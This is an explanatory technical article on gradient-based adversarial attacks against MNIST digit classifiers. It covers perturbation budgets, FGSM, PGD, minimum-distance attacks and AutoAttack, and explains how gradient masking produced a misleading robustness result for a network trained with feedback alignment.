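# Robustness of digit classifiers to gradient-based attacks under different training methods

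## What is a digit classifier, and what does it mean to fool one?

A digit classifier is a program that takes an image of a handwritten digit and returns one of ten labels, 0 to 9. Good neural networks mislabel about one test image in four hundred. But an attacker who knows a network's weights can compute a faint pattern of greys that, when added to a clean "4", makes the network label it "9", often with high confidence, while a person still sees a 4. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called such images adversarial examples. A network is robust to the extent that adversarial examples are hard to find or do not exist.

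The first question is whether a digit classifier trained in some unusual way is harder to fool than an ordinary one. The second is whether classifiers are harder to fool when people can recognise their features, such as a stroke, a loop or a whole digit. Both questions are easy to muddle because "training method", "robust" and "recognisable" can each mean several things.

### From pixels to a label

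The standard collection of handwritten digits is MNIST, which has 60,000 greyscale images for training and 10,000 for testing. American census workers and high-school students wrote the digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a network receives it as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (blank paper) and 1 (full ink).

Take one of these images, a "4". A simple network for reading it has 784 inputs, one layer of hidden units and ten outputs. Each hidden unit holds 784 weights, one for each pixel. It multiplies every pixel by its weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not (the usual name for such a unit is ReLU). Each output unit then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units, and a last step turns the ten sums into probabilities. Leaving out some constants, and writing x for the image and W₁ and W₂ for the two sets of weights:

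h = max(0, W₁x),  z = W₂h,  pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss measures how wrong the answer is. For our "4" it is −ln p₄, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

Backpropagation, the usual learning rule, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It does this by passing the error at the outputs backwards through the network's own weights, layer by layer. Training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole training set.

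Carrying the same calculation one step further back, to the pixels, gives the input gradient:

∇ₓL = W₁ᵀ D W₂ᵀ (p − y)

Here y is the correct answer (1 for "4", 0 for the other nine labels), and D keeps the hidden units that are active on this image and drops the rest. The result is 784 numbers, one for each pixel, and a positive number means that adding ink at that pixel raises the loss. An attack changes the pixels while the weights stay fixed, the reverse of training. The formula doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained, so an attacker can compute the input gradient even for a network trained without backpropagation, as long as its units have usable slopes.

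### How large a change counts as small

An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of 784 changes, one per pixel, that makes a classifier mislabel x + δ when it labels the original image x correctly. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, had a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so the direction of the change matters much more than its size.

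Most later work instead sets a maximum size for the change in advance and counts how many images are misclassified. This maximum is the perturbation budget, ε, and it is measured with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²). Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L∞ norm of 0.3 and an L2 norm of 8.4, while turning one blank pixel fully to ink gives 1 under both norms. An L∞ budget of 0.3 therefore allows a haze over the entire image but not a single dark dot, while an L2 budget of 1.5 allows the dot but only a very thin haze, about 0.05 per pixel.

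A network that resists attacks under one norm may not resist them under another. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that the best-known network trained to withstand L∞ attacks could be fooled by L2 changes as small as those that fool an undefended network.

Papers also write the same budget in different units. An image file stores each grey level as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 is 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1. Some papers also drop the denominator. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 0.3 for digits and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The 8 means 8/255, or 0.031, so the digit budget is almost ten times as large. For a "4" with full ink on blank paper, the common L∞ budgets work out as follows.

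| Budget ε | In 255ths | Paper (0) can darken to | Ink (1) can fade to | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.063 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At 0.1 the image looks like a bad photocopy. At 0.3 the change is obvious, though the digit is usually still legible. Beyond 0.5 the test is pointless because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey.

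*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from the principle that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of the image file, 1/255. For MNIST, it allows much larger changes, ε = 0.25, because the pixels are nearly binary, recording either ink or no ink. People can still read the altered digits easily.

A geometric argument also supports 0.3. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that MNIST training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart in L∞ distance. Any image within 0.3 of a training "4" is therefore at least 0.437 from every training image of another digit, and a classifier that picks the label of the nearest training image would get it right. So a classifier that is both accurate and robust at 0.3 can exist, at least for these images. The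 L2 norm leaves less room. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives 3.03 as the smallest L2 distance between digits of different classes among 10,000 MNIST images, so the same reasoning guarantees correct labels only up to a distance of about 1.5.

An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.3 can sometimes turn an image into a different digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed each of 100 test digits towards a similar-looking digit of another class and asked people to label the results. They counted a change as successful when more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.3, an automatic procedure succeeded for 21% of the images and changes made by hand for 26%. At ε = 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. If a network still gives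 the old label after a successful change, it is wrong by human judgement. These results are consistent with the distances Yang and colleagues measured, which are between images that people actually wrote.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is, strictly, the share it still labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so in practice researchers run an attack and report the network's accuracy on the attacked images. That number is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may lower it. It can be far too high if the network's gradients are a poor guide to which changes cause errors, a condition known as gradient masking.

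For ordinary networks, the gap between the two accuracies is very large. Mądry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, whose units each scan the image for a small local pattern, to 99.2% clean accuracy. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the input gradient, cut this to 6.4% at ε = 0.3.

Much smaller budgets are enough to fool an ordinary network. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) tested an undefended MNIST network against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of one. The network's accuracy was 91.9% at ε = 0.03, 74.6% at 0.05 and 12.8% at 0.09. For an undefended network, most of the loss in accuracy occurs below ε = 0.1. The choice of attack also matters, since the same network kept 33.2% accuracy at ε = 0.09 under DeepFool, an older attack. A robust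 accuracy quoted without its budget, norm and attack is therefore close to meaningless.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its exact input gradient, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. An attacker without the weights can also build a perturbation on a substitute network and try it on the target. If it works there, the attack is said to transfer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability separately in its taxonomy of attacks.

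In an early study, Szegedy and colleagues measured how often perturbations made to fool one digit classifier also fool another. The perturbations that fooled their 100-unit network every time caused errors on 6.6% of images in a similar network with 200 units per layer, and on 28.9% in a linear classifier. These perturbations were only just large enough to fool the original network, so the low error rates are unsurprising. A network that resists perturbations made for another network may therefore still be fooled by perturbations made for it.

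### Learning rule, architecture, representation

Suppose that network A resists an attack better than network B, and that A was trained by an unusual method. The training is only one possible explanation, because the networks may differ in their learning rule, architecture and representation. The learning rule is the procedure that changed the weights. The architecture is the number of layers, the kind of units and any restrictions on the weights. The representation is the set of patterns that the hidden units respond to after training.

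*Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) shows how the effects of a training rule can be confused with those of the network's units. It compares backpropagation with two Hebbian rules, which strengthen a connection when the units at both ends are active together. One is the paper's own rule and the other came from Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield. All three trained networks with 784 inputs, 2,000 hidden units and ten outputs. The Krotov-Hopfield network reached 98.54% clean accuracy, slightly above backpropagation's 98.26%, but its hidden units used a steep power-law response instead of the usual ReLU. With ReLU units it reached only 92.56%, so its higher score was due in good part to the units rather than the rule.

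In their robustness tests, they also barred negative weights in all the networks. That restriction alone lowers backpropagation's accuracy on clean digits from 98.26% to 94.47%, so the backpropagation-trained network in these tests differs from the one most people would train.

The learning rule does not determine the representation by itself either. Goodfellow and colleagues used backpropagation to train the same type of network twice, once on clean digits and once with attacked digits mixed in. The second network's weights looked markedly more localised and easier to interpret. That network was also larger, so the change in images may not explain the whole difference. "Training method" therefore has to cover both the learning rule and the training images, and a fair test of either one holds the architecture, the budget and the attack fixed.

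### Four things that people call interpretable

We should also use "interpretable" carefully, because researchers display at least four different objects, and a person may recognise something in one but not in another.

The 784 weights of a first-layer hidden unit can be drawn as a 28-by-28 picture. Inoue and colleagues drew such pictures for their three training rules. The Krotov-Hopfield units stored complete digits, while the units trained with their own rule stored partial patterns from the centre of the image. Backpropagation gave stronger weights to the borders of the digits, where classes differ.

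One can find the image that most activates a unit by searching real digits, or synthesise it by starting from some input and following the gradient uphill. Szegedy and colleagues searched real digits and found units that seemed to respond most to a lower round stroke or a diagonal one. When they repeated the search with random mixtures of units, they got groups of digits that looked just as coherent. A row of similar digits is therefore weak evidence that a single unit stands for anything in particular.

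*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses that method to picture whole classes of photographs. It also covers the third kind of display, which draws the input gradient itself as a map showing which pixels a class score is most sensitive to. Each map is specific to one image and one network, so a different "4" gives a different map.

Finally, the perturbation differs from the gradient because FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and changes every pixel by the full budget, whether the gradient there is large or tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in the simplest case, a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. The input gradient of a linear classifier is just its weights multiplied by a number, so pictures of the weights and the gradient show the same pattern. The perturbation keeps only the signs from that pattern, and people do not readily see anything in it related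 to 3s or 7s. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

With a hidden layer, the weights also differ from the input gradient, which by the formula above is a sum of the weight pictures of all the active units, some added and some subtracted. Even if each picture shows clean strokes, the sum of hundreds can look like noise. Anyone claiming that interpretable features make a network robust therefore has to specify which of these objects looked interpretable, because evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

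### Why digits, still

MNIST is old and leaves little room to improve clean accuracy. Researchers still use it as a test bed because it is small, needs little computation, and lets them display a trained classifier's weights as images that anyone can judge. In 2026, Inoue and colleagues used it to test deeper networks, citing its simplicity and low computing requirements. Tramèr and colleagues chose it in 2020 because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

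The main drawback of this simplicity is that the pixels are nearly binary. If a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the image reaches the network, it erases a change of 0.3 to a blank or fully inked pixel. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that an ordinary network with this rounding step is about as robust, under the L∞ norm, as the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked digits. However, the network learns nothing about the shape of a 4 from rounding, and rounding offers no comparable help on a colour photograph, where the intermediate shades carry information. The protection is also narrow, since rotating a digit by 20 degrees before attacking it was enough to defeat both networks.

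## How do gradient-based attacks find their perturbations?

Gradient-based attacks use the input gradient to decide how to change the image. They differ mainly in how far they rely on a single gradient. FGSM computes the gradient once, while PGD recomputes it after every small step. Other attacks set no limit on the size of the change in advance and search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

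### From a slow search to a single step

To find the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),  with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards the label l. The constant c sets the balance between them, and they tried different values to find a small change that still produced l. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. L-BFGS would find the smallest change if the loss were bowl-shaped, but for a neural network it gives only an approximation. It is also slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it at more than four seconds per digit on a small convolutional network.

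Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would almost never hit. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. If that is right, the gradient at the clean image already points the way and one step should be enough. That step is FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

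Here y is the correct label, θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. The sign function replaces each entry of the input gradient with +1, −1 or 0. A pixel where more ink would raise the loss gets darker by ε, and a pixel where more ink would lower it gets lighter by ε. The attacker then clips the result so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the sign instead of adding it.

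The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the perturbation is bounded in the L∞ norm. If the loss were linear across the whole budget, a change δ would raise it by the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. An L∞ budget only requires that no δᵢ exceed ε in size, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε, with the same sign as gᵢ. Under an L2 budget, the sum is largest when δ is the gradient scaled to length ε.

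With ε = 0.25, this one step made a classifier with no hidden layer mislabel 99.9% of the MNIST test digits. A maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

### Why small changes add up

A linear example shows where the power comes from. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 784 pixels by a weight and adding up the results, and a positive score means the right label. Every weight has size 0.02, some positive and some negative. With ε = 0.1, the attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so all the contributions point the same way:

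0.1 × 784 × 0.02 = 1.57

Now replace the attack with random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.1 on a coin toss. Most of the contributions cancel, and the score shifts by a standard deviation of only

0.1 × 0.02 × √784 = 0.056

The aligned perturbation changes the score 28 times as much as noise does, although both move every pixel by the same amount. If the clean score is 1, a logistic output gives the right label a probability of 73%. The attack lowers the score to −0.57 and the probability to 36%. Noise would have to deviate by about 18 standard deviations to bring the score to zero.

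In general, the attack shifts the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight, while the effect of noise grows only with √n. The attack is somewhat weaker on real digits because nearly all their pixels are already at 0 or 1, the limits of the range, and can change in only one direction. If half of the changes would cross those limits, the shift in the example falls to about 0.78.

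The linear account explains why a single step works and why random noise does so little. It also suggests that perturbations transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits on a maxout network and giving them to a classifier with no hidden layer. When both were wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored point, which makes them much less linear, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

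In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found further support for the linear explanation. They moved in a straight line from a clean image to an adversarial one and recorded the score of the attacker's chosen label before it was converted to a probability. Over the first 1,000 test images, the score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as the generally accepted one.

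Taken strictly, though, the explanation is wrong. A ReLU network is exactly linear only while the same hidden units stay active, so that D in the input-gradient formula stays the same. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the points along a line at which units switch on or off. It found that a clean image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions, whereas the strict explanation requires them to lie in the same one. The FGSM direction also crossed more regions than random directions did. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed, on balance, against the gradient at the clean image, and perturbations matched that gradient less closely as they grew.

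These findings are compatible if the scores follow a roughly straight line made up of many short segments. The first gradient is then a good guide when the budget is small but a poor one when it is large, which is why attacks take more than one step.

### Many small steps

PGD repeats a small FGSM step and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. For an L∞ budget, the procedure is:

1. Start at a random point by adding a number between −ε and ε to each pixel.
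2. Compute the input gradient at the current image and move each pixel by a small step α along its sign.
3. Project onto the budget: any pixel now more than ε from its clean value goes back to exactly ε away.
4. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then restart from a new random point.

Writing Π for the projection and clipping, each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

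The attack succeeds on an image if any restart ends in a wrong label. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε. The version that starts from the clean image is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced before PGD became the usual name.

For digits, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. The steps add up to 0.4, so a pixel can reach the 0.3 limit with some steps left to change direction. They also tested attacks that use more computation on a network they had trained on attacked digits. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The last attack computes 2,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM.

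Restarts matter because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and each run climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The runs reached very similar losses but ended far apart, with perturbations nearly at right angles to each other. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there could still be an isolated, much higher peak that gradient steps rarely reach.

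Iterative attacks without restarts are also highly sensitive to step size, according to Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) in *WITCHcraft*. They drew the step size at random and got better results than classical PGD on MNIST without extra computation. Restarts are still used to check results on newer networks. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD on colour images with three random starts each. The attacks succeeded more often, but the ranking of the networks did not change.

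Momentum variants, such as Dong and colleagues' 2018 method, keep a decaying sum of past gradients and step along the sign of that sum. This smooths out gradients that keep reversing direction, and it tends to produce perturbations that transfer better to other networks. For a white-box attack on digits, the benefit may be mostly speed. Carlini and Wagner compared plain gradient descent, descent with momentum and Adam, an optimiser that also adapts its step sizes. All three found equally good perturbations, but Adam was much faster. They also warned that clipping can interfere with momentum, because it changes the image without correcting the accumulated gradient.

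### Attacks that look for the smallest change

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, extends an exact formula for the smallest change that reaches a linear classifier's boundary. If the classifier has score f(x) and weights w, the nearest point on the boundary between two labels is at an L2 distance of |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. In the example above, the clean score is 1 and ‖w‖₂ is 0.56, so the distance is 1.79, or 0.064 per pixel when spread evenly over 784 pixels. For a real network, DeepFool computes a linear approximation at the current image, finds which of the nine other labels has the nearest boundary under that approximation, and steps to it. It repeats this until the label changes, then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image just past the boundary.

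On a small convolutional digit network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.20 of the image's L2 norm, compared with 0.25 for the L-BFGS search and 1.0 for FGSM. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, and FGSM took 20. This measure puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm. FGSM also used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε.

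Carlini and Wagner went back to the kind of problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, but changed what the attacker minimises. For a chosen wrong label t, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ)

where Zᵢ is the network's score for label i before the conversion to probabilities. The second term falls as t catches up with the strongest rival label. It stops falling once t leads by κ, which they normally set to zero, and from then on the attack works only on shrinking the change. They wrote each pixel as a function that can only take values between 0 and 1, so no clipping was necessary, and used a binary search to find a good value of c. The choice of objective made a real difference. In one comparison on digits, the usual cross-entropy loss led to changes about a quarter larger than a score difference of this kind.

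On an ordinary digit network with 99.5% clean accuracy, their attack needed an average L2 change of 1.36 to reach the easiest wrong label, while DeepFool needed 2.11. Under the L∞ norm, the averages were 0.13 for their attack, 0.14 for the basic iterative method and 0.22 for FGSM. When they picked the wrong label at random, the basic iterative method still succeeded on every image, but FGSM succeeded on only 42% at any ε. So for L∞ attacks on ordinary digit networks, most of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking more steps, and their attack's more elaborate objective adds little.

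A minimum-distance attack also gives a robust accuracy for every budget, since the accuracy at ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), a later relative of DeepFool, adds random restarts. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, each new run starts in a random direction from the clean image, at half the distance of the best change found so far.

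### How quickly an ordinary network fails

The accuracy of an ordinarily trained network under these attacks is the baseline for judging other training methods. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about a different training method, but it includes accuracy curves for two ordinary convolutional networks under a long PGD attack. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested another network with both FGSM and PGD. The table shows accuracy on MNIST in per cent, with budgets in the L∞ norm. A dash marks a budget with no figure.

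| Ordinarily trained network | Attack and steps | Clean | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boopathy and colleagues, three convolutional layers | PGD, 200 steps | 100 | 53.0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Boopathy and colleagues, two convolutional layers with pooling | PGD, 200 steps | 99.0 | 43.5 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, convolutional | PGD, 20 steps | 99.4 | – | – | 0 | – |
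| Li and colleagues, same network | FGSM, 1 step | 99.4 | – | – | 9.2 | – |
| Mądry and colleagues, convolutional | FGSM, 1 step | 99.2 | – | – | – | 6.4 |

About half of the digits are misclassified at ε = 0.05 and nearly all at 0.1. Boopathy and colleagues used 200 test images, so a value near 50% could easily be off by several points. The difference between their two networks at ε = 0.05 is therefore not very informative.

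However, undefended networks differ in robustness. The one in the FAB paper held up better at ε = 0.05 than either of the two from Boopathy and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 0.13 to fool the network they attacked, and at that size the Boopathy networks would have failed on almost every digit. So if a new learning rule moves the 50% point from 0.05 to 0.1, a different architecture or a longer training run might have done the same.

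The number of steps can also distort such a curve. Boopathy and colleagues attacked their three-layer network at ε = 0.3 with different numbers of steps. Accuracy was 99.0% after one step, 7.0% after ten and zero after 100. A single FGSM step of 0.3 would have lowered accuracy far more than that first step did, so the steps were probably small. If they were 0.01, the size the paper uses for other digit attacks, ten steps could move a pixel by only about 0.1, a third of the stated budget. The accuracy after ten steps is consistent with this, since it is close to the 4.5% in the table for ε = 0.1. An attack can use its full budget only if the number of steps times the step size is at least ε, so this product is always worth checking.

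### Why one step can mislead

FGSM and PGD have similar effects on an ordinary network, which still classifies a few per cent of the digits correctly under FGSM and none under PGD. The results can be very different for a network trained on FGSM examples. Li and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on a mixture of clean digits and digits attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.2, a simple form of adversarial training. Its accuracy was 99.3% on clean digits and 94.9% under FGSM, compared with 9.2% under FGSM for the ordinary network, but only 6.1% under PGD. The PGD attack took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.2, the same limit as FGSM.

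Judged by FGSM alone, the problem would have looked nearly solved. This can happen when the loss rises steeply for, say, the first 0.1 along the FGSM direction and then falls again. One step of 0.2 jumps over the peak and lands where the network is right, while small steps climb to the peak and stay near it. Training on FGSM images encourages this shape because it lowers the loss only at the point where the full step lands. Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure in their FGSM-trained digit networks at large budgets. In their view, FGSM produces such a restricted set of images that a network can learn to handle those and little else. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that the two attacks find similar images, and FGSM is then a reasonable substitute for the small-step attack.

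### Standard attack suites

Even with PGD, the researcher must choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, removes most of these choices and is now the usual standard suite for L∞ and L2 tests. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD with momentum that reduces the step size when progress stalls. One version uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a difference between scores, which helps when the cross-entropy gradient is too small to be useful. The third attack is FAB, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients but tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

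Testing with different kinds of attack matters because the same network's accuracy can vary sharply between them. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, trained a digit network on FGSM images with random starts and tested it at ε = 0.1 with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. The network kept 98.85% accuracy under PGD and 98.84% under Auto-PGD, but only 62.6% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Part of that gap may come from the size of the changes, since Carlini-Wagner is a minimum-distance attack and does not stay within a fixed budget unless the user imposes one. Auto-PGD barely lowered accuracy further than PGD here, so a paper that reports only those two has in effect run one kind of attack.

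## When does a failed attack say nothing about robustness?

A gradient-based attack can fail because no adversarial image exists within the budget, or because the attacker followed a bad gradient and missed the adversarial images that do exist. The reported accuracy looks the same in both cases. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (Akrout, 2019) describes a digit network that lost almost no accuracy under attack. How the attack computed its gradient explains most of that result.

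### A learning rule with random feedback

Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights it uses in the forward pass. Neuroscientists consider this implausible in a brain, because forward and backward connections there are physically separate and no known mechanism keeps their strengths equal. Feedback alignment, a learning rule from Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, avoids the problem by sending the error back through fixed random matrices instead.

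Both rules update the weights of layer l in the same way:

ΔWₗ = −η δₗ hₗ₋₁ᵀ

Here hₗ₋₁ is the output of the layer below, η sets the size of the update, and δₗ is the error signal at layer l. The rules differ only in how they compute that signal:

backpropagation:  δₗ = φ′(aₗ) ⊙ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁)

feedback alignment:  δₗ = φ′(aₗ) ⊙ (Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁)

The term φ′(aₗ) is the slope of each unit at its current input aₗ, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The only change is that the random matrix B replaces the transposed weights Wᵀ.

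The usual explanation for how a network can learn from such a scrambled error is that the forward weights adapt to the feedback matrices until the updates point roughly the same way as the true gradient. Chu and Bacho (2023), in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks*, found that this cannot be the whole explanation, since some networks with high alignment still performed poorly. Feedback alignment does work well on digits. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021), in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to a test error of 1.7% with feedback alignment and 0.91% with backpropagation.

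Akrout trained LeNet networks on MNIST with backpropagation and with feedback alignment, then attacked them with FGSM, the basic iterative method and a momentum version of it. The iterative attacks took ten steps, and the perturbation budgets ranged from 0 to 1. The backpropagation network's accuracy fell to near zero as the budget grew, while the feedback-alignment network's stayed at about 97% under every attack and budget. Akrout concluded that networks trained with feedback alignment can be genuinely robust.

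### The attack followed the wrong gradient

An attack has to carry the error all the way back to the pixels. For a network with one hidden layer, the two kinds of feedback give:

exact input gradient:  W₁ᵀ D W₂ᵀ (p − y)

random feedback:  B₁ D B₂ (p − y)

Only the exact gradient measures how the loss changes when a pixel changes, because the trained network's output depends only on W₁ and W₂, not on the random feedback matrices B₁ and B₂. Yet Akrout attacked the feedback-alignment network with images "generated by FA gradients", which are computed using B₁ and B₂.

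Random feedback can work for training but be useless for an attack. Over many updates, W₂ can align with B₂, but the weights are fixed during an attack. B₁ is even less useful for an attack. No weights lie below the pixels, so training never uses B₁ and nothing makes W₁ resemble it. An attack that sends the error through B₁ therefore moves the pixels in a nearly random direction. In the linear example with 784 pixels, aligned changes shifted the score 28 times as much as random changes of the same size.

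Akrout expected the attacks to be weak. In earlier measurements on two deep networks, the weight updates of the two rules differed by more than 80° in most layers. At 80°, a short step in the wrong direction has only about 17% of the effect of an equally long step along the true gradient. This is a reason to distrust the attack, and we can't infer from it whether the network is robust.

In Akrout's transfer tests, adversarial digits made on the backpropagation network fooled the feedback-alignment network. Images that could fool it therefore existed within the budgets, and the direct attack had missed them. Images made on the feedback-alignment network fooled neither network. Akrout took their failure on the backpropagation network as a failure to transfer, but a simpler explanation is that they were never adversarial.

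Akrout does not report an attack with the exact gradient, although anyone with the weights can compute it. The feedback-alignment network may be as fragile as the other network or somewhat less so, but the 97% figure doesn't show which.

### The grey-image bound

At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which also limits robust accuracy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget. A classifier has to give the grey image the same label every time, and the best guess on the MNIST test set is "1", which is right for about 11% of the images. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 or more therefore cannot exceed about 11%.

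This bound assumes pixels between 0 and 1, and Akrout does not state the scale. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, a robust accuracy of 97% is impossible for the whole upper half of the budgets. If they ran from −1 to 1, an attack can reach the grey image at ε = 1, the largest budget tested. Some programs instead standardise MNIST pixels, dividing them by their standard deviation of about 0.31. An ε of 1 then corresponds to 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the bound does not rule out the result. The transfer test counts against the 97% result on any of these scales.

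The flatness of the curve is also odd. FGSM moves a pixel by the full ε wherever the gradient is not zero. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, moving every pixel by 1 ought to reduce accuracy somewhat, even in random directions. Many entries of the gradient may have been exactly zero, which would have left the "attacked" images almost unchanged.

### How gradients go missing

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes gradient masking as occurring when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are not useful for finding them. Masking varies in degree and is common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on it. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The design of these defences broke the gradient, but ordinary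 training can also break it, as happened with Li and colleagues' FGSM-trained digit network.

One cause is saturated outputs. The input gradient contains the factor p − y, the difference between the network's probabilities and the correct answer, which shrinks toward zero as the network becomes certain of the right label. In exact arithmetic it never reaches zero, but in single precision, once the right label's score leads all the others by more than about 104, the other probabilities round to zero and the whole gradient becomes exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the clean image and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such zero gradients in networks trained on voting data and overcame them with a modified version of AutoAttack's score-difference loss.

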